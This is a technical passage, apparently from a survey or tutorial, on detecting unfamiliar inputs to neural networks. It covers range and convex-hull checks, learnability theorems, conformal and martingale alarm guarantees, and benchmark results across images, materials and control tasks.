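The designer has samples from P, the distribution of familiar inputs, but usually none from Q, the distribution of unfamiliar ones. For example, a check might accept every image whose brightness lies between two limits. It misses no unfamiliar inputs if they are all pitch black, but misses every one if they are all training images turned upside down. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no calculation on those data can show which case applies. Testers can collect unfamiliar inputs and bound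 the miss rate on them, but the bound covers only inputs of that kind.

### How much of the support a range covers

The range check has the simplest guarantee. Take one continuous feature and n training examples drawn independently from P, and add one new familiar input. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the smallest and equally likely to be the largest. The new value falls outside the observed range only if it is one of these two, so

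expected false-alarm rate = 2 / (n + 1)

With 10,000 examples this is 0.02%, whatever the shape of P. The range of a particular training set can leave out more familiar inputs, but the chance that it leaves out more than 0.1% of them is about 1 in 2,000.

A check on d features accepts an input only if every value is in range. If the features are independent, the probabilities multiply:

expected probability inside all ranges = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))^d

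For 10,000 examples and 1,000 features this comes to 82%, so about 18% of familiar inputs cause false alarms. Reducing that rate to 1% would take about 200,000 examples. Independence is close to the worst case, because no form of dependence can push the rate above 20%, which is 1,000 times the 0.02% rate for a single feature. If all the features were copies of one another, the rate would be 0.02% again.

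These figures say nothing about misses. The car on ice still passes both range limits.

### Why convex hulls do worse

The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex set that contains every training point, or equivalently the set of all weighted averages of those points. With one feature, it is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) credits Courrieu (1994) with first using the hull as the region in which to trust a neural network. To test a new point, a program can look for a flat boundary that separates it from all the training data. If it finds one, the point is outside the hull.

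Suppose the car's training speeds run from 10 to 30 metres per second. The hull improves on the separate ranges by excluding the car on ice. But it still includes a car that needs 35 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, although it would need only about 29 on a dry road. The hull includes this point because it lies just under the straight line between the slowest and fastest training examples.

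The hull also excludes nearly all new dry-road inputs. The dry-road data lie on a curve, and a new point on that curve falls slightly below the straight line joining the training points on either side of it. The new point is therefore outside the hull unless it repeats a training speed exactly, so the false-alarm rate is 100% however many examples we collect.

In high dimensions, the problem can arise without a special curve. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes it to volume concentrating near the boundary of high-dimensional shapes. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A typical new point is therefore close to the edge, and few training points lie further out to enclose it.

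Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to zero if the number of examples stays below

2^(d/2) / d

At d = 100 this is about 11 trillion. The figure is only a guide because the theorem concerns the limit, but the required number of examples grows exponentially with d. For separate ranges, it grows in proportion to d.

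They also tested image collections, using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to compute 512 features for each image. They then selected 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Collection | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
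| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so every image outside the hull would be a false alarm. A check that instead used a separate range for each of 30 independent features, set from 50,000 examples, would reject about 0.12% of familiar inputs.

Balestriero and colleagues found that having data with fewer underlying dimensions than features reduces the number of examples needed only if the data lie in a flat subspace. When they generated data along a one-dimensional path that bent through many dimensions, the number needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions. With fewer examples than features, the hull is flat, just as three points in a room form only a triangle. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is then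 useless.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the convex hull of its training set. The CIFAR-10 test images also lay outside the hull when each image was represented by the 64 features that a trained network computed just before its output. In pixel space, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, compared with an average of 4,838 between two training images, so enlarging the hull slightly would not include every test image. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* describes enlarging the hull as one remedy, but the designer then has to choose how far to enlarge it, which in effect means setting a threshold on distance from the hull.

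### Learning to detect inputs that nobody has sampled

Ranges and hulls are only two ways to choose the accepted region. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could choose it well from familiar data alone. Leaving aside the classification of familiar inputs, their measure of error is

risk = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

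where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs at runtime. They consider a family of possible pairs (P, Q). Detection is learnable for the family if some algorithm, given enough samples from P, brings the risk as close as desired to the lowest possible value for every pair.

If P and Q overlap, the best decision in the overlap depends on α, the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If an image is equally likely under both distributions, a check should accept it when α is 1% and reject it when α is 99%. Samples from P contain no information about α, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is therefore not learnable when the family includes every possible pair of distributions.

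Even when P and Q have disjoint supports, so that a perfect check exists, detection remains impossible for algorithms that choose from a set of rules with finite VC dimension, provided that the set meets some mild conditions. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary classification, where the training data include examples of every class, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible.

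For fully connected networks, they found that detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But the theory also requires a set of rules that includes almost every way of accepting some inputs and rejecting the rest. With about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, no real network is large enough to represent so many rules.

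In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC. Because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs, the difficulty is not confined to choosing a threshold.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They showed that disjoint supports do not guarantee learnability even when the algorithm can use any rule, knows α, and decides when it has enough samples.

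The proof puts the unfamiliar inputs in a hole too small to detect from the samples. Suppose familiar inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an algorithm almost always stops within a million samples. Then cut out a hole one billionth wide around some point y, move the few familiar inputs that would have landed there to the point 3, and let every unfamiliar input equal y. The familiar and unfamiliar inputs now have disjoint supports, but the chance that any of a million samples would have landed in the hole is only 0.1%, so the algorithm almost always receives the same data as before and accepts the same region.

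If that region contains y, the check misses every unfamiliar input. To keep the average risk at or below some value λ, the algorithm can therefore accept y with a probability of at most λ/α. (This ignores the 0.1%, which shrinks to nothing as the hole gets smaller.) The hole could be anywhere, so the same limit applies to every point between 0 and 1. When there is no hole, the algorithm must then reject familiar inputs with a probability of at least 1 − λ/α, and these false alarms give

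λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which simplifies to λ ≥ α(1 − α)

If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the lowest risk that any algorithm can guarantee is 0.99%, compared with 1% for a check that never raises an alarm.

The same construction disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that, roughly, detection is learnable if the rules are simple enough for ordinary classification and one of them handles both familiar and unfamiliar inputs well. In the counterexample, each rule accepts everything between 0 and 1 except a single point, and the set of rules has a VC dimension of 1. Simplifying the check doesn't remove the obstacle, which is the lack of unfamiliar examples.

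### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri then asked which further assumptions would rule out such holes. They distinguish non-uniform from uniform learning. In non-uniform learning, an algorithm eventually stops with a good check, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution. In uniform learning, a designer can calculate how many examples are enough before collecting any data.

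| Assumption | Can an algorithm succeed? | Can designers fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between the supports | Yes | If the familiar support has a bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities changes at a limited rate | Yes | If the familiar support has a bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and the familiar support is convex | Only for a single feature | Only for a single feature |
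| Disjoint supports, a convex familiar support, and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | Only for a single feature |

If every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from every familiar one, as in the second row, a ball of radius τ around a training point contains no unfamiliar inputs. A nearest-neighbour check with threshold τ accepts a new input if it lies in at least one of these balls. Under this assumption the check has no misses, and only its false alarms depend on the amount of data.

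To bound them, suppose the familiar support has a diameter of at most R. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the surrounding space into cubes whose diagonal is τ, which takes at most

K = (2√d · R / τ)^d cubes

One training point in a cube is enough for the balls to cover the whole cube. Cubes that each contain less than ε/K of the familiar probability can contribute at most ε to the false-alarm rate between them. Each of the others stays empty after n samples with a probability of at most exp(−εn/K). Adding these probabilities shows that the false-alarm rate is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

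n ≥ (K / ε) · ln(K / δ)

(The formula printed in the paper omits δ, but this one follows from the last step of the proof.) Suppose the diameter is ten times the gap, and ε and δ are both 1%. With two features, K is 800 and about 900,000 examples suffice. With ten features, the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ examples. The bound allows for familiar data in every cube. Real data may occupy very few of them, so a designer may need far fewer examples, but the theorem alone doesn't provide a practical guarantee for images.

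Without a limit on the diameter, no number of examples is enough for every case. For any n, there could be 3n widely separated clusters, of which 2n are familiar and n are unfamiliar. After n examples, at least half of the familiar clusters still contain no examples, and the algorithm cannot tell them apart from the unfamiliar ones, so it must either accept both or reject both.

The third row replaces the gap with a limit on how quickly a density f can change, known as Hölder continuity:

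|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · ‖x − y‖^γ

If the unfamiliar density obeys this limit, it is zero at every familiar point and small nearby. With C = 1 and γ = 1, for example, the density within 0.01 of a familiar point is at most 0.01. Small balls around the training points therefore contain few unfamiliar inputs. If the familiar density obeys the limit instead, it must fall to zero towards any unfamiliar input, so a check can accept only the regions where training points are dense. The first case gives some theoretical backing to distance checks, and the second to density checks.

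If the support of the familiar inputs is convex, it contains the hull of the training points, so a hull check never misses an unfamiliar input. But the check can raise many false alarms. If nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, the hull of any finite sample leaves out almost the entire edge. This extreme case can't occur if the inputs have a density, and the hull then fills the support as examples are added. But the density can still be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin rim, so no fixed number of examples is always enough. The test images that fell outside the hull in 30 dimensions suggest that a similar problem arises with real data.

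These theorems are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular check fails on any particular kind of unfamiliar input. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have favourable properties and tests use average rather than worst cases. This is plausible, but a guarantee needs those properties to hold in deployment, which familiar data cannot confirm. The gap assumption, for instance, seems doubtful for fog, which can thicken gradually from a familiar haze to a white-out.

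### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value gives any detector score a bounded false-alarm rate, without assumptions about the shape of P. Take n calibration examples, compute their scores, and compare them with the score s of a new input, where higher scores indicate less familiar inputs:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

The check raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level, say 1%. The guarantee on false alarms requires the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so it is among the k largest with probability k/(n + 1). An alarm requires the new score to rank in the top 1%, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. Ties can only raise p, so they don't cause extra alarms.

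Suppose the calibration scores are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. A new score of 6 has one calibration score above it, so p = 2/6, or 0.33. Scores of 9 and 9,000 both give p = 1/6, the smallest value possible with five calibration examples, so the check can never raise an alarm at the 1% level. An alarm at that level requires at least 99 examples.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues' 2022 monitor instead used the plain share of 100 calibration images that score at least as high as the new one. At a level of 1%, it raises an alarm when at most one calibration image does so. The false-alarm rate is then 2/101, almost twice the intended level.

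The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 independent calibration examples and a continuous score, the actual rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With 99 examples, about 5% of calibration sets give a rate above 3%. To guarantee a rate for one particular system, a designer needs a larger calibration set or a stricter level.

The guarantee holds even if the score is useless. If the score is a random number, the check raises false alarms on 1% of familiar inputs and catches 1% of unfamiliar ones. A score that ranks unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones, as the density models did with house numbers, can miss nearly all of them and still meet the 1% limit.

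### False alarms over a stream

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so at a 1% alarm level we should expect 360 false alarms an hour. If the frames were independent, the chance of a minute without a false alarm would be about 0.2%.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in an hour to at most 1%, the designer could divide that 1% equally among the hour's 36,000 frames, giving each an alarm level of 0.01/36,000. This works because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each frame. But a p-value that small requires at least 3.6 million calibration examples, and the check would not flag anything less extreme, even if it lasted for minutes.

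Martingale tests accumulate evidence across frames instead. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, set out the mathematics in terms of betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. After frame t, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by a factor E_t that is never negative. If the claim is true, the factor's expected value given everything up to the previous frame is at most 1:

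M_t = E₁ × E₂ × … × E_t, with M₀ = 1

The sequence M_t is called a test supermartingale because, if the claim is true, its expected next value never exceeds its current one. It is one kind of e-process, which is a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 when stopped by any rule that uses only past data and has a time limit.

Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can become large:

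P(M_t ever reaches 1/β) ≤ β

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 units. Since the bets are fair or worse, the expected amount at any time is at most 1 unit. If the chance of having reached 100 by then were more than 1%, that outcome alone would contribute more than 1 unit to the expected amount. So a system that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the stream lasts and however often the system checks it.

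We can turn a p-value into a bet with

E = 1 / (2√p)

If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of E is exactly 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. One frame with a p-value of 0.01 doesn't trigger an alarm, but three in a row at the start of a stream bring the money to 125.

The test can also detect changes that no check on single frames would catch. The aircraft mentioned earlier, for example, sends only steeply banked images, each rare but possible in training. If every image has a p-value of 0.1, a single-frame check at the 1% level never raises an alarm. The running product of the test's bets grows by a factor of about 1.58 with each frame and passes 100 after 11 frames.

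However, a long familiar period makes the test slow to react, because the gambler usually loses money when nothing is wrong. After one minute of independent familiar frames, the total is typically around 10⁻⁵⁰. Surprising frames with a p-value of 0.01 would then need about 7.5 seconds to raise it to the alarm threshold of 100. The designer can fix this by restarting the test every second and raising the threshold to account for the number of tests. An hour contains 3,600 one-second tests, so each needs a threshold of 360,000 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%. Eight such surprising frames in a row at the start of a test are enough to reach that threshold, so the delay is less than two seconds.

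### Dependence between frames

Consecutive video frames are similar, which affects each guarantee differently. The table compares independent frames with the extreme case in which all the frames in an hour are identical. In both cases, the calibration set is so large that each p-value, taken alone, is uniform.

| Test | Independent familiar frames | Identical familiar frames |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at p ≤ 1% on each frame | About 360 false alarms in every hour | 36,000 false alarms in one hour out of 100, none in the others |
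| Alarm at p ≤ 0.01/36,000 on each frame | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm in an hour | A far smaller chance than 1% |
| Martingale alarm at 100 | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | A chance of almost 25% within the hour |

The average number of false alarms per hour is the same in both columns of the first row, because averages add up whether or not the frames are independent. The martingale guarantee fails because it requires each bet to be fair given the past. When the frames are identical, the first p-value determines all the others. If it is below 0.25, every bet wins and the total keeps growing, although nothing is wrong.

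Dependence in the calibration set can break even the guarantee for a single frame. Suppose a designer collects 1,000 calibration frames from ten drives, and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, so there are only ten distinct scores. A familiar frame from an eleventh drive has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a check at the 1% level raises a false alarm about 9% of the time. Taking one frame from each of 1,000 drives would restore exchangeability if the new drive resembles those in the set.

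Successive p-values also depend on each other when they share a calibration set. If the scores in that set happen to be unusually low, every later p-value tends to be too small, and the bets compound the error. One remedy is to add each new score to the set after testing it. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the resulting p-values are independent. But the set then also includes scores from unfamiliar inputs, so a gradual change may come to look normal.

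A designer can reduce the dependence between frames by testing them less often. Frames ten seconds apart might be nearly independent, but collecting three surprising ones would then take at least 20 seconds. The designer also has to justify the assumption that ten seconds is long enough.

Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by testing a claim about the next step given the past. They monitor a learned barrier certificate, a function B that should not increase on average as the system moves. With δ as the change in B at one step, their bet is

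E = 1 + λδ

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the step and small enough to keep E from becoming negative. If the expected change is zero or less given the past, the bet is fair or worse, even when successive steps are strongly dependent. The test needs no calibration set. Its guarantee applies to each run separately, so a 1% limit still allows an average of up to 10 runs with a false alarm in every 1,000. An alarm is evidence that B no longer behaves as required, which can happen without the system being about to enter an unsafe state.

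## How well do the checks detect unfamiliar inputs in tests?

Familiar data alone cannot bound the share of unfamiliar inputs that a check misses, so researchers measure it on unfamiliar inputs they collect. In tests published in 2026, detectors ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose, and also on how developers trained the monitored network.

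### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark consists of a familiar dataset and several unfamiliar ones that share no classes with it. The tester takes a network trained on the familiar dataset, runs a detector on the unfamiliar images and on familiar images that weren't used in training, and calculates the AUROC or FPR95 for each unfamiliar dataset. Large image benchmarks usually use ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, as the familiar dataset.

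OpenOOD, a public collection of datasets, detectors and evaluation code, is still the common reference. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses its code for the experiments, and *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) follows OpenOOD version 1.5 in its choice of datasets. Version 1.5 pairs ImageNet with two "near" datasets, whose classes resemble ImageNet's, and three "far" ones.

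*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on all five datasets. The detectors monitored EVA-02, the most accurate of the eight classifiers the paper compared. The table gives the lowest FPR95 that any detector reached on each dataset. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so guessing would give 95%.

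| Unfamiliar dataset | Group | Content | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Far | Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | Varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Near | Hand-checked images from outside ImageNet's classes | 16.9% |
| Textures | Far | Surfaces and patterns | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | Near | Classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's | 33.1% |

The same network appears very well protected against plants but much less protected against similar classes. Even these figures are optimistic, because they use the best detector for each dataset, while a user has to choose one detector before knowing which inputs will arrive.

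Textures is a far dataset, yet its FPR95 is higher than NINCO's. This may be partly because some older collections contain images of ImageNet classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts it as a mistake. Every image in NINCO was inspected to prevent this.

Krumpl and colleagues added an "extreme" group with handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and a synthetic group with images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. They ran 21 detectors on 56 networks. Which group the unfamiliar data came from explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, more than any other factor, and the near group was the hardest to detect.

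### Why near classes are hard

A photograph from a far dataset can differ from the familiar images in subject, colours, background and style, while one from a near dataset may differ only in a detail, such as the markings that separate two species. A classifier is also unlikely to learn to represent that detail if none of its training classes depend on it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test out of such cases. They started with 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined them to discuss disagreements. The team kept 655 images that clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. Another 962 images did show an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous, so even people with reference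 material struggled to decide whether some images belonged to one of the classes.

All these images went through ImageNet's own collection process, so a detector can't rely on a difference in style between two datasets. Among all combinations of eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, meaning the detector accepted almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. For ResNet-50, an older classifier that many studies still use, the best detector accepted 80.2%. With EVA-02, the AUROC reached 0.842, but detectors still accepted at least 65% of the unfamiliar images at the FPR95 threshold.

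Vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text, did better when they had a list of things an image might show other than the familiar classes. The detector compares the image with the 1,000 familiar class names and with the list of other names, and raises an alarm if too much of the similarity falls on the other names. When the other names came from a general dictionary, eight models had an average FPR95 of 74.6%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked a language model for close relatives of each ImageNet class, which reduced the average to 58.6%. The best single result was 51.2%, from a combination of both lists.

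When they also supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model accepted only 6.0% of the images. Nobody could deploy this version, because it requires knowing in advance what will appear. But it shows that the models represent the differences well enough, and that the main difficulty is anticipating the unfamiliar classes.

With 655 images, the sampling error is below 3.9 percentage points, so the small size of the dataset doesn't explain the poor results. The selection of images matters more, because they had all already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. A deployed system may encounter easier ones.

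### How training changes the result

Developers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier will also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested this on 56 ResNet-50 networks that were trained on the same images and differed only in their training recipes. Some recipes used deliberately misleading images, some blended pairs of images, and others used longer or more elaborate training schedules.

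Accuracy and AUROC tended to rise together up to 76.19% accuracy, the level the original recipe gives, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, they were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). A developer who adopts a modern recipe for its higher accuracy has little reason to expect better detection, and some detectors get clearly worse.

The pairing of training recipe and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either factor did alone. This share rose to 33% when Krumpl and colleagues left out the near datasets, on which nearly all detectors struggle. The detectors SCALE and ReAct, for example, work best on networks trained with the original recipe, which their designers probably used when developing them. These detectors rescale or clip unusually large activations before calculating a score, and newer recipes change those activations.

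SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but that was only 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics of the features in several layers, was more consistent, and its AUROC averaged only 1.7% lower than on the original network. Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained with modern methods, unless the developer can test several detectors on the network itself. Their main study covers one architecture, though a smaller experiment with vision transformers, a newer design, gave similar results.

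### Tuning on the test's own unfamiliar data

Some detectors have adjustable constants or weights, which designers set using examples of unfamiliar data. As a precaution, they usually fit the detector on one half of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the other half. This keeps the detector from memorising the test images, but it can still learn what that particular dataset looks like.

To measure how much this matters, Lee and Kang fitted each detector on all the unfamiliar datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the average AUROC.

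| What they fitted | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset withheld | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, on OpenOOD's validation dataset | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| 13 weights for 13 summary measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| One weight for every feature | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

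A detector fitted with one weight per feature looks almost perfect on ImageNet in the usual test. When tested on a dataset not used for fitting, it keeps only about a quarter of its improvement over the unfitted score on ImageNet, and it does worse than the unfitted score on CIFAR-100. The most common practice, choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation dataset, did not worsen detection.

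A formula explains the gap for linear scores, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Let Δ be the shift from the average familiar features to the average features of the tested dataset, measured in units of the features' normal variation. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the datasets used for fitting. Then

loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Suppose a detector fitted on the tested dataset separates it from the familiar data by 2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. If the other datasets shift the features in a direction 60 degrees from the tested dataset's shift, a detector fitted on them separates the two by only 1 standard deviation, for an AUROC of 0.76. If the directions are perpendicular, it does no better than guessing. On the ImageNet networks, the formula's predictions and the measured gaps had a rank correlation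 of 0.973. The formula assumes that familiar and unfamiliar features vary in the same way around their averages.

The gap between the usual test and the withheld test depended more on whether the detector could tell which familiar class an input resembled than on how many weights it had. Lee and Kang replaced the 13 weights in the table with networks of up to about 540,000 weights that read the same measurements, and the AUROC on withheld datasets hardly changed. They also gave one detector the distances from an image to every class average in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted from smallest to largest. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with the sorted distances. A detector with the fixed order can learn that one unfamiliar dataset tends to lie near, say, the class for stone walls, which doesn't help it detect any other dataset.

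### Results outside photograph collections

Detectors' rankings on photograph benchmarks may not hold for other kinds of input. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine detectors on CLIP, a vision-language model, without changing the model between tests. The energy score was the best at separating 100 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 0.985. When five types of colorectal tissue were the familiar data and other types were the unfamiliar data, its AUROC dropped to 0.436. A detector based on similarity to class names fell from 0.977 to 0.312, which means it usually ranked the familiar tissue as stranger than the unfamiliar tissue. The Mahalanobis distance scored lower than both on photographs (0.931) but did best on tissue (0.796).

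The results were even worse for networks that predict the properties of materials. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) divided crystalline materials by composition or structure, trained a network on the larger group and treated the smaller one as unfamiliar. For example, a network might be trained on everything except nitrides and then tested on nitrides. Five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 usable settings. The best of 15 detectors had an average AUROC of 0.531.

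Yu and colleagues then checked whether the activations contained information that the detectors had missed. They trained a simple classifier on activations labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. The classifier can't replace a detector, because it needs examples of the unfamiliar materials, but it shows what a detector could find. For networks that predict refractive index or resistance to shearing, its average AUROC was about 0.60, and in some settings it was close to 1, so better detectors might help there.

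For the other three tasks, the classifier's average AUROC was about 0.50. The materials often differed substantially in composition, but this difference had apparently disappeared by the layer the detectors used. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict a material's resistance to compression from coarse quantities such as its density, so training doesn't preserve the finer chemical details. A check on the composition itself might do better, but they tested only the activations just before the output.

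In control tasks, detectors can also use the order of events. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that a trained network steers to the ground. They fitted the detectors on 30 normal flights and introduced nine kinds of fault, each in 20 other flights. For each of six faults, the table shows the results of the detector with the highest AUROC. The last column is also an FPR95, but with the classes reversed. It gives the share of normal steps that cause a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of faulty steps.

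| Fault | Highest AUROC | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all sensors | 0.999 | 0% |
| Every movement 2.2 times too large | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements gradually become too large | 0.869 | 49% |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

Noise produces readings that rarely occur in a normal flight. But a late reading was correct a few steps earlier, so it looks ordinary unless the detector compares it with the craft's recent actions. Smaller faults were also harder to detect. The AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times too large, but 0.608 when they were only 15% too large.

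The stuck engine and the oversized movements have almost the same AUROC, but one has three times as many false alarms as the other at the stated threshold. AUROC also doesn't measure how soon an alarm comes. The detector with the highest average AUROC (0.874) predicted the craft's next state from its current state and action. After a fault began, with 334 steps remaining, it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, counting flights without an alarm as 334. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights, and few faulty steps exceeded it. A detector that summarised recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) but took only 49 steps.

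Mittag and colleagues also found a score that mostly tracked how much of the flight had passed. It appeared to separate the steps before a fault from those after it, with an AUROC of 0.901. But on flights without a fault, it separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.812. When they compared each faulty step with the same moment of a normal flight, as in the table, the score's AUROC was 0.539.

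### How many alarms are real

How much an alarm means depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. This would be an excellent result on most of the near datasets above. Among a million inputs, the detector catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900, so only about 1 alarm in 530 is real. In a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

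Even if the detector caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. For half the alarms to be real while the detector still caught 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A conformal check would need at least 10,500 or so calibration examples to set a rate that low. The image studies report FPR95, which is measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so they don't show how many unfamiliar inputs a detector would still catch at the stricter threshold.

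These numbers are for inputs checked separately, so they don't apply directly to a monitor that accumulates evidence across frames. The designer also rarely knows π, and it may change after deployment, so it's worth calculating the share of real alarms for several plausible values of π.

### What to test before relying on a detector

A published ranking can help a user decide which detectors to try, but the user still has to test them on the network the system will use. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automates much of this work. The user supplies a trained network and its familiar data. The tool includes 19 detectors and creates some unfamiliar inputs itself, for example by adding noise to familiar images or inverting their colours. It can then tune a detector for a goal, such as catching as many blurred images as possible while still accepting at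 least 70% of familiar ones.

The tool reports results for each type of unfamiliar input separately, so an average can't hide a failure. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a detector called GradNorm had the highest AUROC for images with added noise (0.89). For images with inverted colours, its AUROC was 0, which means it ranked every inverted image as more familiar than every normal one. Gross corruptions are therefore easy for only some detectors to detect.

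The same results contain a possible error that is worth checking for in other tests. The energy score and the largest logit usually rank images in nearly the same order, so their AUROCs should be similar. But in Azeem and colleagues' results for noise, contrast, inversion, rotation and a set of Japanese characters, the two AUROCs always add up to exactly 1 (0.65 and 0.35 for noise, for instance). This suggests that the tool uses one of the two scores with its sign reversed. A reversed sign couldn't explain GradNorm's results, because correcting it would make GradNorm fail on the corruption it now detects and succeed on the one it now misses.

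The tool tunes and tests on separate images, but both sets can contain the same type of image, an arrangement that Lee and Kang found misleading. A user who tunes on blurred and noisy images should therefore keep another type, such as rotated images, only for the final test. The test should also include unfamiliar inputs from the intended setting that resemble the familiar ones. For a system that reads traffic signs, foreign signs would be more informative than pictures of animals.

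A separate test should measure false alarms on familiar data that was not used for training or for setting the threshold. If the system handles a continuous stream, this test should use complete recordings, so that the user can count false alarms per hour and measure the time between the start of a fault and the alarm.

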